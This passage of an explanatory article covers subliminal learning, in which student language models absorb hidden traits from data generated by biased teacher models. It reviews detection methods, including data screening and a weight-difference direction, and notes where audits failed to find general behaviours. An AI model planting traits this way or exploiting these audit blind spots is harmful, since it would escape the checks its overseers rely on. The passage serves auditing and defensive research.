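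Even then, the terms usually indicate only a general area. A dataset biased towards Catholicism produced words such as "spirituality" and "religion", and the method sometimes confused Reagan with Stalin. The method also can't determine whether the dataset favours or opposes its subject. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets that came entirely from a biased teacher and had one bias each. They did not test lists of numbers. Ordinary text embeddings of such lists seem unlikely to reveal a bias towards cats.

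### Testing the trained model

Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the student's weights instead of the text. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills needed differ between tasks. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1. Exaggerating this direction made the model mention its hidden favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

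The method needs several datasets from the same teacher and a training run on each, and it always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. The experiments covered only animal preferences. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that tests of the finished model could identify preferences linked to a particular word, but none detected a more general behaviour with no such word. Screening the data before training worked poorly or not at all for both.

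Auditors should record which model wrote each part of the training data, and test the student model under the system prompts it will be used with. Testing the teacher is not enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to students to very different degrees.
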